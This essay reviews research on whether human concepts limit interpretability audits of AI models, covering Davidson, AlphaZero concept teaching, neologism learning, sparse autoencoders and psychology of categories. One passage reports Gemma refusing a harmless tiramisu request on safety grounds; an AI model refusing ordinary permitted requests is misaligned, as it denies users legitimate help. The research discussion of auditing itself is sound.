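English has no common noun for "a statement that conflicts with something earlier in the text", but the phrase is easy to understand. Language is compositional, meaning that people can combine a limited stock of words to express an unlimited number of meanings, so an auditor who finds a grouping with no name may only need a longer description for it.

Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this. They allow that a natural-language description may exist for any concept, but they think long descriptions are poor substitutes for words. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and could not easily form "houseboat" or "courthouse". Descriptions get longer quickly when they rely on other unnamed concepts. If a 50-word description mentions four unnamed concepts that each need 50 words, the full description takes about 250 words. If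 each of those four descriptions mentions four more, the total passes 1,000. Coining a word for each concept would keep every description at 50 words.

This is a serious practical problem for an auditor with thousands of features to read, but it doesn't show that she can't understand them. An accurate paragraph about one dangerous feature would be useful even if it were clumsy.

There are more ways to group a model's possible internal states than there are words or phrases to describe the groups. If the states form an infinite set, there are more ways of dividing them into two groups than there are finite descriptions. Real models have finitely many states, but most possible groupings still have no short description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 words, while just 2,000 internal states can be divided into two groups in $2^{2000}$ ways, or about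 $10^{602}$. Pierucci and colleagues, who make this argument, acknowledge that it doesn't show which groupings a trained model uses.

Smell shows a more ordinary limit on describing categories in words. An electronic nose identifies a chemical from the responses of several gas sensors over time, and a network trained on those responses may draw reliable distinctions that people can't describe compactly. Someone could specify the exact sensor readings without conveying what the chemicals have in common. Explaining a category by combining other concepts works well when the listener already understands those concepts. Researchers can measure how much of a language model's activity free text can capture.

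An audit also has to identify how concepts are combined. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active. The system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and an auditor couldn't tell which from a list of active concepts, even though both concepts are human ones. Chalmers also allows that a system might represent something our language can't express, in which case we may need new notation to capture it, perhaps imperfectly.

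### Davidson on untranslatable schemes

Davidson's 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" attacks the idea that different speakers might organise the world in ways that have nothing in common. He connects having a conceptual scheme with having a language, so a scheme completely different from ours would be a language that is largely true but that we could not translate. He argues that our grasp of truth for a foreign language depends on statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the quoted sentence. Without translation, he concludes, we would not understand the claim that the foreign sentences are true.

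He also argues that to work out what speakers mean, interpreters have to assume that the speakers are right about most ordinary things. Disagreements make sense only given that assumption.

A language model that converses in English is plainly translatable at least in part. But the background of agreement that Davidson requires for translation leaves plenty of room for local differences. An auditor might correctly translate nearly everything a model represents about drinks and still be wrong about a coffee feature that responds to coffins. Davidson thought that in such cases there is often no sharp line between having a different concept and having a different belief. The auditor's predictions fail whichever way the mismatch is described.

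It is also unclear how far an argument about speakers applies to features. As Chalmers explains, Davidson's interpreter works only from behaviour, whereas researchers can examine a network's internal states. Pierucci and colleagues describe how one could locate a feature, measure when it is active and change the model's output by altering it, all before knowing what it means. A defender of Davidson could ask what makes such a feature a representation. By the standard that Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt, activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. The last condition is hard to check before anyone has identified what the feature is about, though a good set of examples might identify this without a translation.

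### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most general statement of the hopeful view in their *principle of explanatory optimism*, which is that people can understand the generalising algorithms networks learn. The strong version covers everything important to a system's behaviour, and the weak version covers most of it. People may need plenty of time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought. The principle therefore requires only that people could come to understand the model's concepts, not that they already have them.

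Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds are similarly universal and can understand whatever any comparable mind understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow this comparison from the physicist David Deutsch. They limit the principle to systems in some "explanatory complexity class", but they leave the definition of that class, and of what counts as "most" of a model's behaviour, to later work.

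They argue only that interpretability depends on this conjecture, because explaining models to people would fail if people could not understand most of what matters in a model. That gives researchers a reason to investigate the conjecture, and perhaps to work as though it held, but it is not evidence that the conjecture is true.

Even if the principle is true, auditors could still miss a great deal. It covers only algorithms that generalise, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models also memorise some answers and rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. The weak version permits exceptions, and a rare dangerous behaviour could be one of them. An explanation might also take months of study to understand, which would make it of little use to an auditor who has a week.

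## The case that people can learn the concepts they lack

An auditor who cannot describe a feature today may be able to learn what it responds to. On this middle view, models have concepts that people lack, but audits are limited by people's present vocabulary, which researchers can expand by finding a model's concepts, naming them and teaching them. Hewitt and colleagues want to coin words for machine concepts. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can, with help, master things slightly beyond what she could manage alone, so a new word is useful only if its concept is within that range.

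A researcher can test whether someone has learned a concept without asking for a definition. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "machine concept" to any property that some function of the machine determines, even "neuron 1383 fires". The learner sees a new input and predicts whether the property is present, and the researcher checks the prediction against the machine.

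### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from its network. This match with human concepts may not extend to every part of a chess model. In a different network of grandmaster strength, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) could read concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from early layers, but only 50% to 65% from deeper layers (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*).

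In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

AlphaZero combines a network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues chose positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, because these were likely to involve ideas it had learned late. For each position they took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from its search. They then looked for a vector $v$ such that

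$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \geq v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for every } t \leq T$$

where $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations $t$ moves into the better and the worse line. The vector therefore stands for something that is more present all along the better line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured vectors with few non-zero entries, to leave out irrelevant information.

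Many vectors found this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice, first for teachability. They collected other positions that satisfied the inequality for the same vector. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program's move on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

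The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran human grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through the network, and worked out the main directions along which each set of activations varied. They then measured how well $k$ directions from each set could rebuild the vector:

$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \text{error}_k^{\text{human}}(v) - \text{error}_k^{\text{AlphaZero}}(v)$$

They kept a vector only if this was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of those remaining. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. A concept counts as novel here if human games don't express it well. This is weaker than saying no human player knows it, because a grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely comes up in play.

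All four players had held a world championship title. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept per stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

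| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would match a score of 7 out of 16. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error is 0.12, but eight rises, three ties and two falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. At 0.3 the average gain would still be more than twice its standard error, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

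One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without that advance, White would be lost. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, and called the idea useful but "not natural".

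Chess players already know the ideas of provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in how it combines such ideas and in which positions it considers them. If so, the experiment is relevant to the modest version of the argument for a limit, in which people overlook groupings they could understand. It is weaker evidence about concepts that people would find truly alien.

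Schut and colleagues describe this concept only loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, and they acknowledge that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. The player apparently learned something that nobody could put precisely into words. An auditor might likewise learn to predict a feature from examples but struggle to explain in a report what she had learned.

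The experiment also had no human control group. Some of the student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles before taking the same final test. The players may have just learned to look for quieter and stranger moves. Schut and colleagues, who call the study a proof of concept, raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. Each stage had only about four puzzles per concept, so differences in difficulty could also have changed the scores.

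The filters make it impossible to tell what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The rejected candidates may have been useless or too hard to teach. One filter tested whether another version of AlphaZero could learn a concept, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a person could. Players failed to improve on five concepts, all of which had passed this filter.

### Coining words that a model can define

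The grandmasters managed without names, but an auditor who wants to discuss a concept needs some way to refer to it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, developed the proposal to coin words into a method. A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the method adds one more. It has four steps:

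1. Freeze the model, so that nothing it has already learned can change.
2. Add a new word and train only its embedding. The training prompts are ordinary questions followed by a request for an answer of the new kind. Training makes answers that show the concept more likely, relative to the model's usual answers.
3. Ask the model what the word means, which Hewitt and colleagues call *self-verbalisation*. They asked for synonyms, and also put 12 open-ended questions to the model. A second model condensed the replies into one long description.
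4. Put the synonym or description in the word's place and see whether the model behaves in the same way. This is *plug-in evaluation*.

They tried this with seven concepts on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, using 2,100 training examples for each concept and 100 new questions for testing. The score is the share of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training answers that a word or description closes:

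$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{usual score}}{\text{score of training answers} - \text{usual score}}$$

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
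| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

Long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words. First synonyms closed only 25% of the gap on average, and only 15% without one success, "statement" for single-sentence answers. This gives auditors a reason to prefer paragraphs to one-word labels.

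However, a description can produce the right behaviour without being accurate. The training answers for the "wrong answers" word were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, but the long description contained instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters, to refuse to engage fully, or to make spelling mistakes. It closed 127% of the gap because such replies also score as incorrect. An auditor relying on it would expect gibberish and could miss a fluent, false answer. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description affects the model in roughly the intended way, but the auditor would still need to test cases where the description and the concept imply different behaviour.

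Some of the synonyms Gemma gave for its learned words looked wrong but worked. When Hewitt and colleagues asked for synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". They then asked Gemma ordinary questions and added "Give me a lack answer". The average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers and ended with "Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, whose median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4.

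Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because models treat them as related and people don't. Another is "unrivaled", which moved Gemma 25% of the way towards flattery. If a model uses a word in this private sense when it writes a label, a human reader could misunderstand the label even though another model would not. "Lack" may be less alien than it seems, since a person given such an odd request might also guess that it meant a sparse answer. Other synonyms may be left over from training. The embedding for flattery started as a copy of the one for "single", which could explain why Gemma offered "unique" and "unmatched" as well as "unrivaled".

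People chose all seven concepts and produced the training answers by giving a model plain instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Each concept therefore already had an English phrase before training, and in self-verbalisation the model only had to recover something like it. This is evidence that a model can describe a concept it learned from examples alone, but not that it can explain a grouping for which nobody has a phrase.

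Two further experiments used concepts that a model defined. In their earlier paper, Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for something "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused on safety grounds. The answers it rated lowest were often refusals, so a person could learn something about its standards from the word.

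In the later paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Few people could say what makes a text more probable under Gemini. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt instead. This shows that one model can learn another's standard through a single word, but the experiment didn't test whether people can learn it.

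### Finding concepts nobody listed

People have to pick out examples of a machine concept before they can coin a word for it. SAEs might help, since they don't need a list of concepts to start from. Their record looks mixed, but Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that SAEs fail and succeed at different kinds of task.

SAEs have done poorly when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Peng and colleagues cite an evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues that used 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A simple classifier gained nothing from using SAE features instead of the model's original activations. This is unsurprising, because an SAE only approximates the activations and loses some of their information. In another evaluation, Wu and colleagues tried to make a model mention a given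 concept. Asking for it in the prompt worked better than turning up an SAE feature.

The successes came when researchers wanted to find out which concepts mattered. Movva and colleagues used SAE features to generate hypotheses about why some news headlines attract more readers, and human raters found these more helpful than hypotheses from other methods. Lindsey and colleagues examined a language model's features as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit", and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. Experiments that altered the features confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme.

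Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can check a discovery afterwards. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, someone can label the headlines independently and test whether those about protests attract more readers. An unreliable feature then leads to a wasted test, whereas in a detection task it produces wrong answers. Peng and colleagues propose using SAEs the same way in audits, for example to find which details of an application influence a model that screens job candidates. This kind of check can expose false leads, but it can't reveal a concept that the SAE never separated out.

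Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if nobody specified it in advance. They define concepts through natural-language descriptions, so their argument doesn't cover groupings that no phrase describes, and every feature extracted with an SAE still needs a label.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, measured how much discovering concepts can help. They extracted an image classifier's concepts with an SAE, had GPT-4.1 name each one from ten images that activated it and ten that didn't, and built a concept bottleneck model from the named concepts. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model reached 72.2% accuracy when about five concepts accounted for nearly all of each class's score. A bottleneck built from concepts that a language model had proposed in advance reached 62.2% under the same restriction.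 The original classifier reached 76.2%.

So concepts taken from the model itself, with ordinary names, recovered most of what the preset list missed. This gives some support to the view that models and people share categories, since familiar phrases were enough for most of the task. But De Santis and colleagues treat each name as only a hypothesis about what the SAE feature does, and they train the bottleneck on fresh labels instead of using the feature directly. Accuracy alone can't confirm the names either. In a test on bird photographs, real concepts beat random words when few concepts could contribute, but the advantage largely disappeared at ten or more because the scores carried extra information unrelated to the concepts' names.

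### Whether this would work in an audit

Chess is well suited to teaching people machine concepts, because AlphaZero supplies a correct move for every puzzle and the players can see that it wins games. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) argues that people adopt a machine's strategy only if they can easily recognise that it works better, learn it from others and pass it on. The paper's counterexample is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can. Scientists use its predictions, but as of 2025 they had not gained the kind of new intuitions from them that Go and chess players had gained from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

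An auditor may have even less to go on than those scientists. The concept she most needs to learn might be one that makes a model behave badly, in which case she couldn't confirm that she had understood it by getting better results. She can still predict when the feature will be active and check her predictions against the model. That would show whether she had learned the grouping, but she would need separate tests to find out how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

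The quality of the teaching matters too. Researchers call a system an *ultra-strong* learner if people perform better after it teaches them than they could by studying the examples alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding version of this test, in which scientists must use what an AI has taught them to solve problems they couldn't solve before. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), people used electrical circuits to learn a strategy for choosing the most informative examples, then had to apply it in two related domains. Some taught themselves, some read explanations that language models had helped to write, and some read explanations by experts. The study concluded that the language models' explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy. Explanations from newer models may work better, but fluency alone doesn't show that an explanation has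 taught its reader anything.

Teaching is also slow. Schut and colleagues needed four world-class players to test 13 concepts, and gave each player a different set because the puzzles took so long. Auditors could study only a tiny fraction of the 34 million features in Sonnet's largest dictionary this closely, and would have to choose which ones to study before knowing what the features meant.

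## Whether models sort things as people do

How much an auditor needs to be taught depends on how closely a model's categories already match her own. In the 1970s, psychologists worked out much of what we know about human categories. Researchers have since tested AI models with similar questions and some of the same word lists.

### How people categorise things

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* that certain attributes tend to occur together. Creatures with feathers, for example, are more likely to have wings than creatures with fur. Many psychologists and anthropologists had assumed instead that the world has no natural divisions and that children learn how to divide it from their language. Rosch and colleagues predicted that the basic level would consist of the most general categories whose members still share many attributes.

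Two hundred students had 90 seconds per word to list attributes, and an attribute counted only if at least 6 of the 20 students who saw the word listed it. After seven judges corrected the lists, "furniture" had no attributes left. Table, lamp and chair averaged 7.0, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair averaged 7.8, so the step from furniture to chair adds nearly all the information. In another experiment, students heard a name, saw a picture half a second later, and pressed a key to show whether the two matched. For matching pairs, they took an average of 535 milliseconds with basic names like "chair", 591 with broader names and 659 with narrower ones.

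Anthropological work had suggested that the basic level for plants and animals would be kinds such as oak and maple, or trout and salmon. But the corrected lists had 14 attributes for birds in general and only 16 for kinds such as eagles and sparrows, so for these students the basic level was "bird". Rosch and colleagues wondered whether a fish expert would know enough about trout and salmon to have a different basic level.

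Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested this idea with dog experts and bird experts, who served as novices in each other's field. When naming pictures as quickly as they could, the experts used a narrow name such as "robin" 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time outside it, where they used a basic name 76% of the time. They could also confirm narrow names in their own field as quickly as basic ones. Bird experts used narrow names more often than dog experts did (74% compared with 40%), perhaps because birdwatching is largely about telling species apart, while many dog experts work with only one or two breeds.

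Tanaka and Taylor think expertise makes narrower categories easier to use. They did not conclude that experts acquire a new basic level, since even to an expert, "dog" is still the most general category whose members look alike. Expertise probably has the same effect on people who name features. A security specialist might write "buffer overflow" where a generalist would write "error in code", and the generalist could learn the difference.

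*Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) contains the classic typicality ratings for items in 10 categories. People rated an orange as a very good example of a fruit and a squash as a poor one. Rosch and Mervis proposed that typical members share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with other categories.

People are least certain about borderline items, so there is no single human boundary for a model to match. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural Categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then asked again in another session. The students agreed that chairs are furniture and that cucumbers are not. They disagreed with each other about items in between, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

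Psychologists have two main explanations of typicality. According to prototype theory, people compare a new object with a summary of the category, such as an average bird. According to exemplar theory, they compare it with the individual members they remember, and a robin seems typical because it resembles many of them. Both theories predict that people will rate robins as more typical than penguins, but they differ over an unfamiliar bird that looks almost exactly like a penguin. It is far from the average bird but very close to the penguins people remember, so someone who relies on exemplars should easily accept it as a bird.

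A model could also represent a category as a prototype or as many separate cases. A single direction in activation space works more like a prototype, because it places every input on one scale. If the model used separate cases instead, an auditor who looked only for directions might find only part of the category.

### Why people favour the middle level

Rosch and colleagues explained the basic level by *cue validity*, which is how reliably an attribute indicates a category. Feathers, for example, are a very reliable sign of a bird. A later measure, *category utility*, asks how much knowing an object's category improves one's guesses about its features:

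$$U(c) = P(c)\left[\sum_f P(f \mid c)^2 - \sum_f P(f)^2\right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is the share of all objects that belong to category $c$, $P(f)$ is the share that have feature $f$, and $P(f \mid c)$ is the share of the category's members that have $f$. The probabilities are squared to model someone who guesses that a feature is present as often as it is. If half the objects have the feature, she guesses it half the time and is right in half of those cases, so she correctly names it for a quarter of the objects.

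Suppose eight objects fall into two broad classes, furniture and vehicles. These divide into four middle classes (chairs, tables, cars and buses) with two objects each, and each object, such as a kitchen chair, is also its own narrow class. Each broad class has one distinctive feature, each middle class has three, and each narrow class has one. A kitchen chair therefore has five features: one that all furniture shares, three that only chairs share, and one unique to it.

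Altogether there are 2 features that half the objects have, 12 that a quarter have, and 8 that only one object has. Someone who doesn't know an object's class can expect to name this many of its features correctly:

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 12 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + 8 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 1.375$$

The table shows how much it helps to know the class.

| Level | Features named correctly, given the class | Gain over 1.375 | Share of objects in each class | Utility per class |
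|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 1 + 6 × ¼ + 4 × 1/16 = 2.75 | 1.375 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| Middle | 1 + 3 + 2 × ¼ = 4.5 | 3.125 | 1/4 | 0.78 |
| Narrow | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 | 3.625 | 1/8 | 0.45 |

Knowing that something is a kitchen chair lets you guess the most features correctly, but only one object in eight is a kitchen chair. Half the objects are furniture, but you can infer few features from that. The middle level best balances the number of objects covered with the number of correct guesses.

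An expert might know three unique features of each narrow class instead of one. This raises the narrow level's utility from 0.45 to 0.67, but it also raises the middle level's from 0.78 to 0.97, which is still the highest. This fits Tanaka and Taylor's view that expertise makes narrow categories more useful without replacing the basic level.

Which level scores highest depends on the features a learner registers. If the broad classes had three features each and the middle classes only one, the broad level would score higher, at 0.94 to 0.66. A model could therefore be given the same objects as people, categorise them just as sensibly, and still favour a different level because it registers different features.

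### Language models and human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three of the classic word lists from the 1970s, which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. They collected the vectors that more than 40 language models use to represent these words. For each model, they used the k-means algorithm to group the vectors into clusters of near neighbours, with as many clusters as human categories. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using *adjusted mutual information* (AMI), which is 0 when two groupings agree no better than chance and 1 when they are identical.

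The vectors at the models' input scored about 0.45 on average, compared with about 0.55 at each model's best layer. Every model beat chance, though choosing the best layer after seeing the scores favours models with many layers, as it did when researchers compared vision models with language models. Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times larger. Word2vec did about as well as many modern models at their best layers. Everyday categories like fruit and furniture seem easy to learn from text, which supports the argument that models inherit our categories from our writing.

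A score of 0.55 is hard to judge without knowing how well two people would agree. The lists include poor examples, such as a bat under "bird" and a bandaid under "clothing", the kind of items on which McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed. A second person sorting the same items would probably score well below 1 too.

The match was much worse for typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the resulting order with human typicality ratings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orders were the same, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. Most models scored below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, while most of the models built to generate text were below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best matched the human typicality ratings less closely than the input vectors did.

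This is evidence of a mismatch, though the measure is crude. How close two word vectors are can depend on things besides typicality, such as how common the words are or whether they fit the same places in a sentence. A model might also represent typicality in a way this measure doesn't detect.

Shani and colleagues also conclude that human categories are inefficient compared with those of language models, perhaps because people need flexibility more than compactness. They score a set of categories by

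$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta D$$

where $I(X;C)$ is how many bits of information an item's category gives about which item it is, and $D$ is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category. They set $\beta$ to 1, and a lower score is better. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of clusters they tried.

That result was close to inevitable. The distances in $D$ come from the model's vectors, and k-means chooses its clusters to make those distances small, whereas the human categories weren't fitted to the vectors at all.

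An example with four animals shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's vectors lie along a line, with robin at 0, bat at 1, penguin at 5 and mouse at 6. With two clusters, k-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the mouse, which gives a $D$ of 0.25. People pair the robin with the penguin and the bat with the mouse, which gives a $D$ of 6.25. Both groupings carry one bit of information, and adding this to $D$ gives totals of 1.25 for the model and 7.25 for people. Now suppose we place the animals by how similar people judge them to be, with robin at 0, penguin at 1, bat at 5 and mouse at 6. The two totals swap, which makes the model's grouping look wasteful.

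The comparison confirms that models and people group things differently, but it doesn't show that either grouping is more efficient. A fairer test would score both groupings in both spaces, or in a third space fitted to neither. Studies of colour naming, which measure distances by human perception, find that human categories are close to efficient. Shani and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's $\mathcal{L}$ score and its results on a broad test of knowledge, so it isn't obvious what a model gains from a better score.

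### What models say when asked

Psychologists usually study people's categories by asking them, and researchers can ask models too. Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, showed two small open models 50 pictures of each of 565 kinds of thing and asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision's answers contained the basic-level name for 60% of the pictures, and Molmo's for 52%. Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, because both rates are above 50%.

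The 50% baseline is weak because, with three levels to choose from, a model could use basic names more often than either alternative and still use them less than half the time. The true rate could also be higher or lower than the measured one. Some mismatches may be misidentified objects or synonyms rather than names from another level, while some narrow names probably counted as basic because they contain the basic name, as "sports car" contains "car". Tanaka and Taylor's figure of 76% for people outside their field gives a rough human comparison, but it comes from only a few kinds of dog and bird.

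Sawyer and colleagues then asked the models to name the relevant kind of expert, claim to be one, and describe the picture again. Basic names fell from 60% to 54% of Llama's answers and from 52% to 49% of Molmo's. The difference between fields was far larger for Tanaka and Taylor's experts, from 76% to 43%. Some of the models' small drop may have come from the 30-token limit on answers, since the models used several tokens to introduce themselves.

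The paper's statistics also overstate the strength of the evidence. A z-score is a difference divided by its standard error. Sawyer and colleagues report z-scores of 77 and 17 for these two drops, but their own counts give about 14 and 7. For the difference between living and non-living things, they report 38 and 30, but the counts give about 7 and 4. Even the corrected scores are calculated as if all 28,250 pictures were independent, although a model that writes "dog" for one picture of a dog will probably write it for the next. In the extreme case where all 50 pictures of a thing got the same kind of answer, Llama's difference between living and non-living things would be about one standard error.

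The result can depend heavily on how researchers ask. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list properties, situations or associations for 293 abstract nouns such as "justice". It sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory or bodily, emotional or internal, social, and purely verbal. It then checked whether the models used each kind for the same words as people did. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97 with each other. The leading models gave more verbal associations than people and fewer emotions and internal states.

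When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on set scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or morality, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, not far below the estimated human limit of 0.89. Larger models were better at rating but not at listing. The models could apply human distinctions when given them, but on their own they didn't use them the way people do.

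This difference matters for audits, which often look for abstract things such as deception or manipulation. Someone who asks a model whether a set of texts involves deception supplies the category, while someone who asks for a free description lets the model choose it. Automated labels are usually free descriptions, so they might lean towards verbal associations, although Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test models on labelling features.

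Models also have trouble with exceptions, so a model can be right about planes in general and wrong about a particular plane. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) measured how likely models are to continue "Airplanes are" with "fast", and how that likelihood changes when the description is more specific. Strong engines should make "fast" more likely, and broken engines less likely. Details that should strengthen an expectation did so 82% of the time in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, but only 50% of the time in the largest, with 32 billion, which is no better than chance. Mun and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise the bare statement more firmly. Models of every size adjusted poorly when the context should have weakened an expectation.

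### What vision models group by

A person's answers are hard to compare with distances between a model's vectors, so in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) gave people and networks the same task, picking the odd one out of three pictures. They used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. For a network, they found the two pictures with the most similar activations and counted the remaining picture as its choice. They then worked out a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices, 68 for people and 70 for VGG-16, an older image classifier.

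Most of the human dimensions described what things are, such as food or animals. The network's dimensions more often described how things look, such as round or green, or mixed the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with text, so training on language may bring a vision model's categories closer to people's.

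Overall, the similarities between objects in VGG-16 correlated at 0.55 with those for people. To check the names that people had given to the network's dimensions, Mahner and colleagues highlighted the parts of a picture that affected a dimension, generated new pictures to maximise it, and altered pictures to see whether it changed as expected. All three of these standard methods broadly supported the names. But when they compared the network's "animal" dimension with the closest human one, the network's was low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. An auditor who had relied on the standard methods could easily have missed this.

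The network and people also often picked the same odd one out but used different dimensions to do so. Agreement on the answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has the human category.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extended the work to 162 vision models. They broke each model's similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension appeared in the other models. They also asked people to judge 1,059 of the dimensions from example pictures. Raters saw neither a meaning nor a visual property in 78% of the dimensions that models shared least, compared with 4% of those that models shared most. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better than the other half (42% correct compared with 37%, with 33% expected from guessing).

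Comparisons between models had left open whether models might be converging on distinctions people can't understand. For pictures of objects, at least, people can interpret nearly all the distinctions that models share most. This is good evidence that models and people share many of their categories.

But dimensions found in only one model affected how it arranged the pictures about as much as shared dimensions did. The correlation between how widely models shared a dimension and how much it contributed was only 0.08. So vision models seem to have many important dimensions that people can't readily interpret, which is some of the best evidence so far that human categories limit what audits can reveal.

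People may still be able to understand these dimensions. Mahner and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions at 50 for every model, which could have forced some dimensions to combine unrelated things. The raters only had to classify each dimension, and someone who studied one for an hour might find a phrase that describes it. A dimension can also affect how a model arranges pictures without having much effect on the model's answers.

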